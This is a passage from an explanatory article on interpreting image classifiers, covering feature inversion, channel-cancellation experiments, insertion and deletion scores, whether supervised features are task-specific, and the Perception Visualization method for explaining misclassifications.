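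Shu also measured how much the channel pictures have in common. For each photograph, Shu found the single picture that, when scaled separately for each channel, accounted for the most of the channels' total energy. On average, this picture accounted for 77.4% of the energy for ConvNeXt-Base on CUB-200 and 95.9% for ResNet-50 on Oxford-IIIT Pet. In controls with scrambled or random channel pictures, it accounted for at most 15.2% and 19.7%, respectively. When Shu first subtracted the average channel picture, the shares fell to 13.4% and 24.1%, close to those of the controls. The channels therefore share essentially one average picture of the scene.

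It is much less certain that the channels contain this picture, because the derivatives can supply the scene themselves, as in source-grounded inversion. In a later study, Shu illustrates this with a network whose only feature is the length of the picture vector, h = √(x₁² + x₂² + …). No decoder could draw the scene from that one number, but the derivative of h with respect to pixel j is xⱼ/h, so the vector-Jacobian product returns the photograph with only its contrast changed. The signals from all channels also pass back through the same early layers, which probably makes their pictures more alike.

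How the correctors are trained also matters. On a scale where 1 means perfectly even energy, the channel pictures for CUB-200 scored 0.894 with trained correctors and 0.869 with untrained ones, so the energy was already spread evenly before training. Adding a mild penalty on spread lowered the score to 0.739 and made the reconstructions slightly more accurate.

The class picture also differs from the class score in how it treats activation strength. The logit is the sum of each channel's average activation times wᵢ, but the correctors remove most of the information about that activation's strength. A channel that barely responds to the photograph can therefore count as much in the class picture as one that responds strongly.

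The foreground gain did not appear when Shu adapted the method to ViT-B/16 and tested it on 185 pet photographs. The sum concentrated no more on the animal than the separate parts did. This might mean the transformer combines its features differently, but the inversions were also poor, correlating with the photographs at only 0.217.

### Removing pixels and removing channels

Two of Shu's experiments measure the classifier's output instead of relying only on the pictures. One uses insertion and deletion, two standard scores for maps that rank pixels by importance. Deletion removes pixels from the photograph in order of importance, usually by painting them a uniform colour, and records the probability of the predicted class after every step. Insertion starts from an empty or heavily blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order. Each score is the area under the curve that plots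 this probability against the share of pixels changed.

Suppose the probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 as each quarter of the pixels is removed. The deletion score is then about 0.29. If it falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 instead, the score is about 0.54. The lower score is better because the map ranked the pixels that matter higher. For insertion, a higher score is better.

Shu made a map from the strength of each pixel in the class picture and compared it with the maps from Grad-CAM and two of its successors on ConvNeXt-Base.

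| Photographs | Score | Adjoint inversion | Best of the three other maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.762 | 0.628 |
| CUB-200 | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.164 | 0.409 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | Insertion | 0.817 | 0.746 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | Deletion | 0.384 | 0.571 |

These differences are large, but better rankings may not fully explain them. Maps from adjoint inversion are finely detailed, while Grad-CAM maps are smooth. Deleting pixels in the order of a detailed map leaves many small, scattered holes, which could disturb a classifier more than one large hole of the same total area, even in unimportant places. A map with equally fine detail in the wrong places would be a useful control.

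In the other experiment, Shu removed channels instead of pixels. Shu marked the tail in one photograph of a Birman cat and ranked the channels by the share of energy in each channel's picture that fell on the tail. Shu then used this ranking for all Birman photographs in the test set. With 70% of the channels set to zero, the average probability of "Birman" was 0.61 when Shu removed the channels with the largest share first, 0.88 when Shu removed those with the smallest share first, and 0.83 when the order was random. With 40% set to zero, the probabilities were 0.84, 0.94 and 0.90, respectively.

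The channel pictures therefore contain some information about which channels matter for predicting the breed, but this does not show that the classifier recognises Birmans by their tails. A channel whose picture is brightest on the tail may also respond to the fur or the face, and the experiment did not compare the tail with another region.

Removing parts of a network can also mislead. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that when researchers disable some attention heads, later components partly compensate, so the measured effect reflects both the removal and the compensation. Such compensation isn't a problem in the Birman experiment, because only the output layer comes after the removed channels. But the output layer wasn't trained on features with 70% of the channels missing, so its response to them may be unusual.

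### Editing the background instead of drawing it

In the November 2026 follow-up, Shu tested the cancellation without inversion, by editing photographs and measuring the network's response. One set of experiments used 444 new photographs and a ResNet-18 trained on Oxford-IIIT Pet. Shu made small edits to either the animal or the background, using content from four other photographs, and calculated how much each of the 512 final channels contributed to the change in the predicted class's logit.

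Let P be the total contribution of the channels with positive class weights and N that of the channels with negative weights. The interference ratio for one edit is

R = (P + N)² / (P² + N²).

The ratio is 0 when the two groups cancel completely, 1 when there is no net interaction and 2 when they contribute equally in the same direction. For example, it is 1/13, or about 0.08, when P = 3 and N = −2. Shu combined the four edits of each photograph into one ratio.

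The average ratio was 0.906 for background edits (95% confidence interval 0.868 to 0.944) and 1.089 for edits to the animal (1.054 to 1.125). In a separate set of 128 photographs, the ratios were 0.858 and 1.122. The background cancels more than the object, as the inversions suggested, but the cancellation is weak. For given values of P² and N², the net change in the logit is proportional to the square root of R, so a ratio of 0.906 makes the background's effect only about 5% smaller than it would be without any interaction (√0.906 ≈ 0.95). In 178 of the 444 photographs, the two groups did not cancel at all.

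Shu's grouping by weight sign is also only one way to divide the channels. With random groups of the same sizes, the ratio for the background was 0.79 higher. With each channel counted separately, it was 9.26, which means strong reinforcement. Channels within each group mostly pushed the logit in the same direction, and this outweighed the opposition between the groups.

More cancellation also doesn't mean that the classifier uses the background less. When Shu blurred the photographs heavily, the background ratio fell from 0.906 to 0.619, but the energy of the net background response rose from 0.0035 to 0.0056 because the separate contributions had grown. Accuracy fell from 87.6% to 25.9%. Testing whether a classifier uses the background requires looking at the absolute change in its output.

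In another set of experiments, Shu blended natural textures into the backgrounds of 1,024 bird photographs at 5% strength, leaving every pixel of the bird unchanged. To test whether the features retain such an edit, Shu split the channels at an intermediate layer into four fixed blocks and estimated the network's response to the edit twice, once from one block and once from all the other channels. The cosine similarity between the two estimates was higher for the same photograph than for different photographs with the same texture, by 0.56 to 0.60 at the third of ResNet-18's four stages and by 0.87 to 0.88 at block 6 of ViT-B/16. The estimates covered less than half of the response's energy, but they show without any reconstruction that information about the background is spread over many channels.

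Shu then added the typical response to a texture edit directly to the features of four networks. Shu divided the later computation into four paths to the output, for instance through the attention layers or around them, and computed the same kind of ratio, which now runs from 0 to 4. As a control, Shu repeated the measurement with random changes of the same size.

| Network | Ratio for background texture | Ratio for random changes |
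|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.158 | 1.133 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.754 | 1.377 |
| Swin-T | 1.113 | 0.992 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.284 | 0.277 |

Only ViT-B/16 shows cancellation, and it cancels random changes just as strongly, so the cancellation is not evidence of a mechanism aimed at backgrounds. Swin-T, also a transformer, slightly reinforces the texture, so transformers do not cancel backgrounds as a general rule. The two ResNets also reinforce the texture. The ratio again depends on how one divides the network. It rose from 0.284 to 0.409 when Shu grouped the same computation in ViT-B/16 by depth instead of by layer type.

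### An intervention in a vision transformer

These ratios describe how contributions add up, but cancellation can also be tested. If some units oppose the effect of a background edit, weakening their response to the edit should increase its effect. Shu used separate photographs to select two groups of 384 units from the 3,072 in block 10 of ViT-B/16. On 264 new photographs, Shu then reduced each group's response to the edit by 10% without changing its response to the unedited photograph.

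Weakening group A increased the edit's average effect on the margin between American coot and brambling by 0.00019 logits and reduced its effect on the margin between black swan and ruffed grouse by 0.00011. Weakening group B reduced the effect by 0.00008 for the first pair and increased it by 0.00041 for the second. For each group, Shu read both margins from the same run of the network. The same units can therefore oppose the background's influence in one comparison and support it in another.

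This is better evidence of cancellation than any picture, because Shu changed the network's response and observed the predicted result on new photographs. The effects are tiny, though, partly because the edits and the reduction were small. They are also averages, and only 97 of the 264 photographs showed both changes for group A and 115 for group B. An earlier attempt with blocks of neighbouring units found no clear opposition, which suggests that the opposing units are scattered through the layer.

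The follow-up is quite critical of treating inversions as evidence of what a network uses. For the pet photographs, Shu ranked eight small pixel edits by their predicted effect on the output. A ranking based on the network's derivatives correlated with the measured effects at 0.994, compared with 0.014 for one based on a closed-form inversion. Interference ratios computed from LAC pictures were also nearly unrelated to the ratios measured in the network, with correlations of 0.11 for the object and 0.09 for the background. The inversion method even changed whether the picture shared by the channels cancelled or reinforced itself, with partial cancellation for LACs (a ratio of 0.50) and strong reinforcement for the closed-form method (33.9).

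Shu concludes that inversion is a "hypothesis-discovery instrument" and that claims about what the network uses need measurements and interventions in the network itself. Inversion does slightly better than chance as a source of hypotheses. On 1,020 bird photographs, channels chosen from inversions affected the margin by 0.002 more than random channels of equal strength.

Both studies are by the same researcher, so independent support matters. The AlexNet experiment from 2020 supports the claim that training leaves unneeded information in the features. Hu and colleagues cite similar findings in people, where researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of these signals predict how the person categorises it. Neither result concerns cancellation. The masking experiment by Zhang, Torres and colleagues is evidence against complete cancellation,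 since VGG-16 became much less confident without the background, though the unnatural look of the masked pictures may also have lowered its confidence.

### A procedure for testing a region

The follow-up suggests how to test a region found with a reconstruction. For example, a classifier might use ResNet-50's features to tell blue grosbeaks from indigo buntings, and a reconstruction might show the grosbeak's wing clearly but not the branch under the bird. The numbers in this example are invented.

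1. Choose both regions before looking at any change in the output. They should have the same area and, if possible, a similar distance from the centre of the picture.
2. Record the margin m, here the logit for grosbeak minus the logit for bunting. Logits are preferable to probabilities, which hardly move when they are close to 1. Suppose m is 4.0.
3. Alter the wing and leave all other pixels unchanged, then do the same to the branch. Adjust the strength so that the average pixel change is equal in both. Suppose the margin changes by 2.5 for the wing and by 0.3 for the branch.
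4. Apply equally strong changes to 99 patches of the same size at random positions. If two of them change the margin by 2.5 or more, the probability of such a result for a random patch is about (2 + 1) / (99 + 1), or 3%.
5. Repeat everything with several kinds of replacement and on many photographs. Average the absolute changes, because increases and decreases would otherwise offset each other.

One should check the margins against every plausible competing class, as the example with classes A and B shows.

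Replacements must be realistic because a classifier may react to the damage to the image instead of the loss of content, as ResNet may have done with the grey squares on MNIST. It would be better to replace the wing with a bunting's and, as a control, with another grosbeak's. Both replacements leave a seam, but only the bunting's wing removes the chestnut patch. If the margin falls much further with the bunting's wing, the wing's content is probably the reason. To test the patch alone, one can recolour it blue and keep the feathers' texture.

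A generative image model can also fill a region to match its surroundings. But if the original region contained a chestnut wing patch, the model may paint it back in because the rest of the bird is typical of birds with that patch. One should therefore check that the filled region differs from the original in the feature being tested.

If altering the retained wing changes the margin much more than altering random patches does, the classifier uses something in the wing. If altering the wing changes the features but hardly affects any margin, the features retain the wing but the classifier doesn't use it, at least for these replacements. If altering the branch has a large effect, the features contain something about the branch that the reconstruction doesn't show.

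A small change in the margin has other possible explanations. The beak and the wing may each be enough to identify the species, so altering only one has little effect. One can check this by altering them separately and then together. The test may also be too insensitive. Su and Zhang had this problem when they tested whether the features of video classifiers encode the speed at which a drone approaches or recedes. They found a correlation of 0.08, but their experiment could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more, a limit they confirmed by adding artificial signals of known strength. For an image classifier, one can check that the procedure finds a region known to matter, such as a planted shortcut.

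### Why feeding the reconstruction back is a weaker test

A simpler test is to give the reconstruction to the classifier. If the label stays the same, the retained regions seem to have been enough for the prediction. This test can't show which regions mattered, though, because it changes them all at once.

i-RevNet's features determine the photograph exactly, so the reconstruction is the photograph and always gets the same label, whether the network relied on the bird, the leaves or both. In the two-channel example, a perfect reconstruction likewise contains the background and gives the same logits, so we can't tell from this match that class A ignores the background and class B uses it.

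An imperfect decoder can also keep the label the same by filling in a typical grosbeak wing from its prior, or change the label just by blurring the picture.

A more informative version replaces one region at a time, for example by pasting the reconstructed wing into the otherwise unchanged original photograph and measuring the margin. Reconstructed patches from random positions serve as controls. If the margin stays the same, the details that the reconstruction lost in the wing were not needed in this photograph. The classifier may still depend on the details that the reconstruction kept, and testing this requires altering the wing itself.

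## Testing whether the features are specific to the task

Suppose a reconstruction shows the grosbeak's wing clearly but blurs the branch under it. The classifier may have learned to keep the wing and drop the branch because it was trained on species labels. But a network of the same design might keep sharp, high-contrast objects whatever labels it was trained on, and then the reconstruction would reveal little about the task. To tell these explanations apart, we need to compare classifiers trained on different tasks.

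### Two claims about supervised features

Nash, Kushman and Williams (2018), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, call it "conventional wisdom" that supervised features are specific to the task, keeping what helps to predict the label and discarding the rest. The strictest version of this claim is

I(X; Z | Y) = 0,

where X is the picture, Y its label and Z the features. It means that someone who already knows the label learns nothing more about the picture from the features. In a network without randomness, every photograph of a grosbeak would have to produce exactly the same features.

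The rival to the claim that supervised features are specific to the task is that they still describe the picture in general. Let N be a property that is independent of the label, such as the background colour when backgrounds are chosen at random. The features are generic with respect to N if a decoder recovers N from them as well as it would from the features of an otherwise identical classifier trained to predict N.

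If the strict claim were true, a squared-error decoder would return the same picture for every grosbeak, the average of the grosbeak photographs in its training set. A generative decoder would draw a new grosbeak in a new setting each time. If the features were fully generic, both decoders would reproduce the individual bird and its branch as far as the network's design allowed, and retraining the classifier with other labels would make no difference. Real classifiers can lie anywhere between these extremes, so a test has to measure how much the labels change what the features retain.

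### The same pictures with different labels

The cleanest test changes only the labels. For example, each picture could have a handwritten digit in the left half and a piece of clothing in the right half, paired at random so that a decoder can't predict one from the other. One classifier learns to classify the digit, and another, with the same design and initial weights, learns to classify the clothing. Decoders of the same design then learn to reconstruct the same pictures from each classifier's features, and each decoder's reconstructions give a retention score for each half. The scores in this example are invented.

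| Region | Classifier trained on digits | Classifier trained on clothing | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Clothing | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

The choice of labels changes the digit's retention by 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 and the clothing's by 0.85 − 0.50 = 0.35. These comparisons are fair even if clothing is harder to reconstruct than digits, because each involves a single region and uses the same reference autoencoder. Compared with the untrained network, training on digits raised the digit's retention by 0.20, while training on clothing lowered it by 0.10.

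Generic features would give the two trained classifiers equal scores in each row. Strictly task-specific features would give a score of zero for the half that the classifier doesn't need. Even the half it needs would score well below 1, because the features would preserve which digit it shows but not the handwriting.

No published study seems to have run exactly this test with reconstructions. The closest is the shape, texture and colour experiment in *What shapes feature representations?*, where Hermann and Lampinen measured retention with linear classifiers instead of decoders. Each picture had one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and each network learned to distinguish seven values of one of these properties. Networks with the same architecture started from the same weights.

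Even before training, colour could be decoded perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, shape less well, and texture least well. Training the network to classify one of these properties made that property easier to decode, unless decoding accuracy was already 100%. In AlexNet, training only partly suppressed the other two properties. They were easiest to decode from the last convolutional layer and became harder to decode through the fully connected layers, so features can look fairly generic at one layer and more task-specific at the next.

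Hermann and Lampinen also compared which pictures the networks represented similarly. Networks trained on different properties resembled each other less than they resembled an untrained network. The labels therefore shaped the features, but didn't remove all information about other properties.

In another of their experiments, shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, but AlexNet's features represented colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In some layers, shape was harder to decode than before training. A region that is missing from a reconstruction may therefore still be highly informative about the label. If the beak and the wing each identify a grosbeak, a classifier may learn the easier one and neglect the other.

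*Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) covers parts of the matched test in experiments on coloured digits and faces. The first experiment followed a small network as it learned to name digits with random foreground and background colours. The digit's share in the features grew during training, closely tracking accuracy. A matched version would train a second network to name the colours. The second experiment inverted FaceNet, a network that identifies people, and glasses remained visible in reconstructions from every layer. Although glasses are not part of a face, they may well help with the task, because people who wear them probably do so in most of their photographs.

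*Discriminately Decreasing Discriminability with Learned Image Filters* (2011) describes two learned filters applied to the same faces, one meant to preserve expression and suppress gender, and the other to do the reverse. Labelling accuracy was 96% for expression and 58% for gender after the first filter, and 64% for expression and 86% for gender after the second. The information needed for the two tasks is therefore largely separable, so a classifier could in principle keep one part without the other. However, these filters were explicitly trained to suppress one attribute, which ordinary training on labels does not require.

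### When two contents overlap

Capsule networks provide a test in which the two contents share the same pixels. A capsule is a group of units that outputs a short vector. The last layer has one capsule per class, and the length of each capsule's vector indicates whether that class is present. The individual numbers in the vector can describe the object's style and position.

*Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017) applied a capsule network to pairs of overlapping handwritten digits. Each image contains two digits of different classes, shifted by up to 4 pixels and laid one over the other, with an average overlap of 80% (*Efficient-CapsNet*, 2021). The network had an error rate of 5.0%. A decoder then reconstructed each digit separately from one of the two most active capsules, including the pixels that belonged to both digits. Each of these reconstructions belongs to one class, unlike a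 reconstruction from an ordinary layer.

Reconstructions from a capsule network are weak evidence about what labels alone teach it, because the network is also trained to reconstruct the images. *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024) describes the two parts of the objective, a margin loss for the classes and a squared reconstruction error, and notes that the decoder encourages the capsules to encode how each digit looks. The capsules may retain details of the handwriting because doing so reduces the reconstruction error. A fairer test would be to train the capsules on labels only and fit the decoder afterwards.

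Horikawa and Kamitani (2022), in *Attention modulates neural representation to render reconstructions according to subjective appearance*, studied attention by scanning the brains of seven volunteers as they looked at two superimposed photographs of equal contrast and attended to one of them. The same blend appeared with either photograph as the target, so the experimenters knew the attended content while the stimulus stayed the same. They translated each scan into features of the network VGG19 and searched for a picture that matched those features.

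Raters then decided which of the two photographs each reconstruction resembled more. They chose the attended one about 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and the effect was statistically significant in six of the seven volunteers. Horikawa and Kamitani also compared the decoded features with those of blends that mixed the two photographs in different proportions. On average, the attended photograph made up 56.4% of the best-matching blend, close to the 55.6% that volunteers reported when they adjusted a blend to look like what they had seen. In an earlier analysis, *Attention biases neural representations of hierarchical visual features* (2019), Horikawa and Kamitani had found that the decoded features were closer to the attended photograph in 213 of 240 combinations of person, brain area and network layer.

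A similar design would work for classifiers, with different labels replacing the instruction to attend. Two networks could learn from the same blends, one to name the first photograph and the other to name the second. One could then find the blend that best matches each network's reconstructions. The blend's proportion should shift towards the photograph that the network learned to name if the features are task-specific, and stay at 50% if they are generic.

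### Evidence that training shapes what the features keep

Nash and colleagues measured how much information a classifier's features retain during training. They fitted a generative decoder that assigns a probability p(x | z) to every possible picture x given the features z. This yields a lower bound on the mutual information,

I(X; Z) ≥ H(X) + E[log p(x | z)],

where H(X) is the total uncertainty about the picture. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the bound first rose and then fell considerably. It was much higher for a classifier that had only 100 training pictures and had overfitted to them. Both results fit the idea that learning a task well involves discarding other content. The bound also depends on how well the decoder reads the features, though, so some of the change may reflect their format.

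*What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (2020) also shows this loss visually, with several pictures generated from the same features at two late layers. After 10 passes through the training data, the samples still had the original background colour. After 200 passes, the backgrounds of horses varied, and so did the colours of cars and trucks. The network had become less sensitive to colours that rarely affect the label, though it still kept some irrelevant content. The results by Schneider and Vlachos agree with this, since the classifier's reconstructions differ more from the reference autoencoder's with each layer.

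Changing the training objective can also change how much an encoder retains. Allakhverdov and colleagues compared SigLIP and SigLIP2, two transformers that learned from pictures paired with text instead of class labels. SigLIP learned only to match pictures with their text. SigLIP2 has the same architecture, but its training also included writing captions, predicting hidden parts of the picture and self-distillation, in which a network learns to match the outputs of another version of itself.

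The researchers trained decoders on 115,000 photographs at four resolutions, from 224 × 224 to 512 × 512 pixels. To score a reconstruction î of a photograph i, they passed both through a judge S, which was either SigLIP2 or a separate encoder called CLIP, and computed the cosine similarity

cos(S(i), S(î)).

SigLIP2's reconstructions scored higher at every resolution with both judges. Two statistical tests on 1,000 photographs gave p-values of at most 0.0002 in every case, so the difference is reliable, though not necessarily large.

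The result is plausible, because predicting a hidden part of a picture requires local detail that matching it to a text often does not. But SigLIP was trained on only the English part of a dataset called WebLI, while SigLIP2 was trained on a multilingual part, and the additional pictures and texts may have contributed to the difference. The comparison also can't show which of the added objectives mattered, or whether SigLIP2 retained more of the main objects, the backgrounds or both.

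### Pictures that only one classifier can read

A 2026 experiment went further and produced pictures that are useful to one chosen classifier and almost useless to others. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Feature Compression for Model-Specific Representations*, wanted to prevent anyone from reusing a submitted picture with a different model. Their method works in four steps:

1. An encoder compresses the picture into 512 numbers with some random noise.
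2. A mask sets the numbers that matter least to the chosen classifier to zero.
3. A decoder turns the remaining numbers into a new picture of 224 × 224 pixels.
4. The chosen classifier, with fixed weights, labels the new picture, and its error guides the training of the encoder and decoder.

The objective is the classification error plus λ times a penalty on the information in the 512 numbers. It has no term that rewards resemblance to the original picture. Guo and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100 with four classifiers, using each once as the target.

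| Target classifier | Accuracy on original pictures | Accuracy on transformed pictures | Best of the other three on transformed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 85.5% | 70.1% | 1.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 83.6% | 68.6% | 1.6% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 88.3% | 72.2% | 1.0% |
| VGG16 | 76.6% | 67.9% | 1.0% |

The mask was not essential. Without it, the targets still reached 67% to 71% accuracy and the others stayed near 1%, which is what guessing gives with 100 classes.

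This result does not prove that each classifier relies on its own task-specific features, since all four perform the same task. The transformed pictures must contain information about the class, because the target classifies them correctly about 70% of the time. The other classifiers fail because they did not learn to use information in that form. The encoder and decoder may have learned to produce patterns that trigger the target's responses, much as adversarial attacks do, and these patterns need not resemble the features the target normally uses in photographs.

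Results may differ for natural images. *What do Deep Networks Like to See?* (2018) compared reconstructions from autoencoders matched to different classifiers and concluded that the classifiers all use a common portion of the input, which can be as little as 10% of the signal for a ResNet.

A smaller experiment by Guo and colleagues used two different tasks. They transformed CIFAR-10 pictures for a classifier that only distinguished living from non-living things. On the transformed pictures, this classifier was right 96.75% of the time, while the accuracy of a classifier for all ten classes fell from 76.2% to 17.6%. CIFAR-10 has six classes of animals and four of vehicles, so someone who knew only whether the object was alive could guess its class correctly 20% of the time. The ten-class classifier therefore did no better than someone guessing from that distinction alone.

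This shows that a picture can support one task while being nearly useless to an existing classifier for a finer one. Guo and colleagues did not test classifiers retrained on the transformed pictures, and they acknowledge that retraining might recover some accuracy. Without that test, the low accuracies don't establish an upper limit on how much useful information the pictures contain.

### Evidence that classifiers keep more than the labels need

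Content irrelevant to the task is least likely to remain in the logits, because a classifier could in principle output the same 1,000 scores for every picture of a class. Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered colours and rough layouts from AlexNet's class probabilities. *Augmenting Supervised Neural Networks with Unsupervised Objectives for Large-scale Image Classification* (2016) later reported almost perfect reconstructions from every AlexNet layer, including the last. Its decoders, from a type of model called a what-where autoencoder, also receive the positions of the maxima from the pooling layers. Those positions carry a lot of information about the picture, so the reconstructions don't show what the logits alone contain.

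In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave their decoder only the logits and random noise. The decoder was a generative adversarial network that produced 64 × 64 pixel pictures, and its discriminator scored them on how real they looked and how well they fitted the logits. The reconstructions preserved colours, textures and the general background, but often lost the left-right orientation, the exact positions of objects and the number of objects of the same kind. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that the classifiers lost orientation and position because their training included mirrored and shifted copies of pictures.

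Teterwak and colleagues inverted an ordinary ResNet-152 and a robust one, whose training had included pictures with small changes designed to mislead it. Four people compared reconstructions of 64 photographs and judged the robust network's to be closer to the original in 76.5% of comparisons. The robust network's reconstructions also had a lower perceptual distance from the originals (0.314, compared with 0.376 for the ordinary network). When the decoder's random noise was changed, the ordinary network's reconstructions varied more. The two networks learned the same labels, so the labels alone don't determine how much a classifier retains.

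The robust classifier's logits allowed fairly good reconstructions of handwritten digits and clothing, although the classifier and the decoder had seen only ImageNet photographs. Features that kept only information about ImageNet classes could hardly have allowed this. But when Teterwak and colleagues passed reconstructions of correctly classified photographs back through the classifiers, the robust one labelled only 54% of them correctly and the ordinary one 49%. A reconstruction can therefore show the right background colour without conveying the object's class.

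These classifiers date from 2019 or earlier, and the decoder is also old. More recent work has measured the surplus without relying on how a picture looks.

Furutanpey and Bunte trained three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 using only its 20 coarse labels, each of which covers five fine classes. The networks predicted the coarse class with about 85% accuracy. New classifiers then predicted the fine class from the 20 coarse logits with 44% to 45% accuracy. If the logits revealed only the coarse class, that accuracy could have been at most 20%, because the five fine classes in each coarse class are equally common.

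This result rules out the strict claim for these networks, even at the final layer. The fine classes probably remain distinguishable because they resemble different wrong coarse classes, and the small scores reflect this. The new classifiers reached 62% to 63% from an early layer, so at least some of the fine detail became harder to read on the way to the logits. Hermann and Lampinen found the same for properties that a network did not have to predict.

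A classifier can retain information that it tends to neglect in its decisions. When shape and texture conflict, standard ImageNet networks usually go by texture, so they might label a cat with elephant skin an elephant. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) trained linear classifiers to decode the shape and texture of such images from the networks' layers. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, shape was easier to decode (77.9% accuracy) than texture (65.6%). Just before ResNet-50's pooling layer, texture was easier to decode (80.9%) than shape (66.2%). Shape became harder to decode after pooling and in AlexNet's fully connected layers, so some shape information is lost only in the final layers.

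Reconstructions of altered features give a further sign of generality. Allakhverdov and colleagues looked for a change to SigLIP2's features that would swap red and blue in the picture. They found that one matrix Q was enough. Multiplying the features f at every position by Q,

f* = Qf, with QᵀQ = I and QQ = I,

produced nearly the same reconstruction as swapping the colours in the photograph itself. The two conditions mean that Q preserves lengths and that applying it twice restores the original features, just as swapping two colours twice does. The researchers estimated Q from 1,024 photographs, and it also worked on new ones. SigLIP2 therefore encodes colour in much the same way for very different objects. This is what one would expect of a general description, although colour is hardly irrelevant to an encoder that learns from text.

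### Two songbirds and a faded patch

Comparing the indigo bunting with the blue grosbeak tests a single region, the grosbeak's chestnut wing patch. ImageNet has a class for the bunting but none for the grosbeak, so ResNet-50 never had to learn to tell the two apart. Strictly task-specific features would not need to preserve the patch, and it fades in reconstructions from later blocks.

Furutanpey and Bunte tested whether the difference between the species had faded too. They took photographs from a collection of 200 bird species, cropped them around the bird, and computed the features at the ends of blocks 13 to 16. For each block, they trained a squared-error decoder on ImageNet photographs for 100,000 steps. They then trained two kinds of classifier on 4,794 bird photographs to identify the species. One kind passed the features through a further trainable part of ResNet-50. The other was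 a complete ResNet-50 adapted to the decoder's blurry pictures.

Furutanpey and Bunte trained every reader twice. The table gives both results for choosing between the two blue species in the 60 test photographs.

| Output of | Accuracy from features | Accuracy from reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| Block 13 | 96.7%, 96.7% | 91.7%, 88.3% |
| Block 14 | 95.0%, 96.7% | 86.7%, 85.0% |
| Block 15 | 93.3%, 93.3% | 88.3%, 86.7% |
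| Block 16 | 93.3%, 93.3% | 83.3%, 81.7% |

From block 13 to block 16, the readers of features fell from 58 correct answers out of 60 to 56, while the readers of reconstructions fell from an average of 54 to 49.5. The reconstructions therefore suggest a much larger loss than the features do. With so few photographs, neither decline can be measured precisely, but the features gave better results at every block.

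A decoder trained to minimize squared error can produce such a difference because it averages over the possible images. Suppose the features show that the wing has a chestnut patch but leave five equally likely positions for it. In the best reconstruction, each position is then one fifth chestnut and four fifths blue. An observer sees a slightly dull wing, even though the features are enough to establish with certainty that the patch exists.

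Nash and colleagues reconstructed handwritten digits, which they had shifted, rotated and distorted at random, from the features of a classifier with global pooling. A squared-error decoder produced little more than a blur. Given the same features, a generative decoder drew sharp digits in different places, but with the same style and rotation each time. The features had lost the digit's position but kept the rest, which the squared-error decoder had hidden by averaging over positions.

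A perfect squared-error decoder would leave a faint tint on the grosbeak's wing, and a trained reader might detect it. Real decoders may not learn to produce even this tint, because drawing the wing patch correctly would barely reduce the average error. If the patch covers 3% of a photograph and such birds appear in one training photograph in a thousand, it accounts for 0.003% of the training pixels. A reader trained to identify species might still succeed on the same photograph, because its training rewards finding small differences between birds.

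The 93.3% is also limited evidence that the features are generic. ResNet-50 may have learned to recognise buntings using features that respond less to grosbeaks, and those features would separate the species without specifically recording the wing.

One could test whether the features at block 16 preserve the patch by recolouring it blue in half of a set of grosbeak photographs. The other half would be edited in the same way but keep the patch chestnut, so that traces of editing could not distinguish the two halves. A new reader would then try to tell the halves apart from the features. If it succeeded on birds it had not seen before, the features would have to contain the patch's colour, however faded it looks in the reconstruction. Failure would not rule this out, because a stronger reader might still succeed.

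## Explaining misclassifications and finding shortcuts

When a classifier mislabels a photograph, a Grad-CAM map marks the region that raised the wrong label's score, but a person looking at that region usually sees only the object that is really there. Decoding the classifier's features into an image may give a better idea of how it represented the object.

### Perception Visualization

Giulivi, Carman and Boracchi (2022), in *Perception Visualization*, combine the two. A Grad-CAM map determines which part of the picture to show, and a decoder supplies what appears there. For the pixel at position (i, j) and colour channel k, the result is

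p(i, j, k) = (1 − m(i, j)) + m(i, j) · y(i, j, k),

where m is the map for the chosen class, scaled from 0 to 1, y is the reconstruction, and a value of 1 in every channel is white. Where the map is 0 the picture is white, and where it is 1 the reconstruction appears unchanged. In between, the reconstruction fades. A dark pixel with the value 0.2 and a map value of 0.25 comes out at 0.75 + 0.05 = 0.80.

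Giulivi and colleagues applied the method to a ResNet-50 that they had adapted to the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC. Their decoder reconstructs photographs from the output of block 16 by minimising

L = 0.2 · L_pixel + 0.4 · L_structure + 0.4 · L_feature.

L_pixel is the squared error. L_structure is the negative of the structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and local patterns. L_feature is ‖E(y) − E(x)‖², the squared difference between the features of the reconstruction y and those of the photograph x.

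The feature-matching term is there because a decoder trained only on pixels might learn to return the original photograph whether or not the prediction was correct, which would explain nothing. The term favours pictures that the classifier encodes in the same way as the original. However, the original matches its own features perfectly, so a perfect decoder would still return it. The term can only influence which imperfect picture the decoder produces when it fails to recover the photograph.

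In one example, the classifier labelled a neon sign as a television, and the visualization shows a rectangular object that resembles a television screen. PASCAL VOC has no class for neon signs, and Giulivi and colleagues suggest that the training set may have contained too few of them. A developer could add more, although the researchers did not test whether this would correct the error. A blurred picture of a bright rectangular sign might also look like a screen regardless of what the classifier predicted.

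To check how much the decoder contributes, Giulivi and colleagues trained another on 8,000 ImageNet photographs instead of PASCAL VOC. In their four examples, the features that seemed to explain the errors, including those of a train, a television and two dogs, were still visible. This makes it less likely that the explanations depend on a particular training set. But ImageNet also contains trains and televisions, and more than a tenth of its classes are dog breeds, so both decoders could have learned to draw the same things.

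### Two user studies

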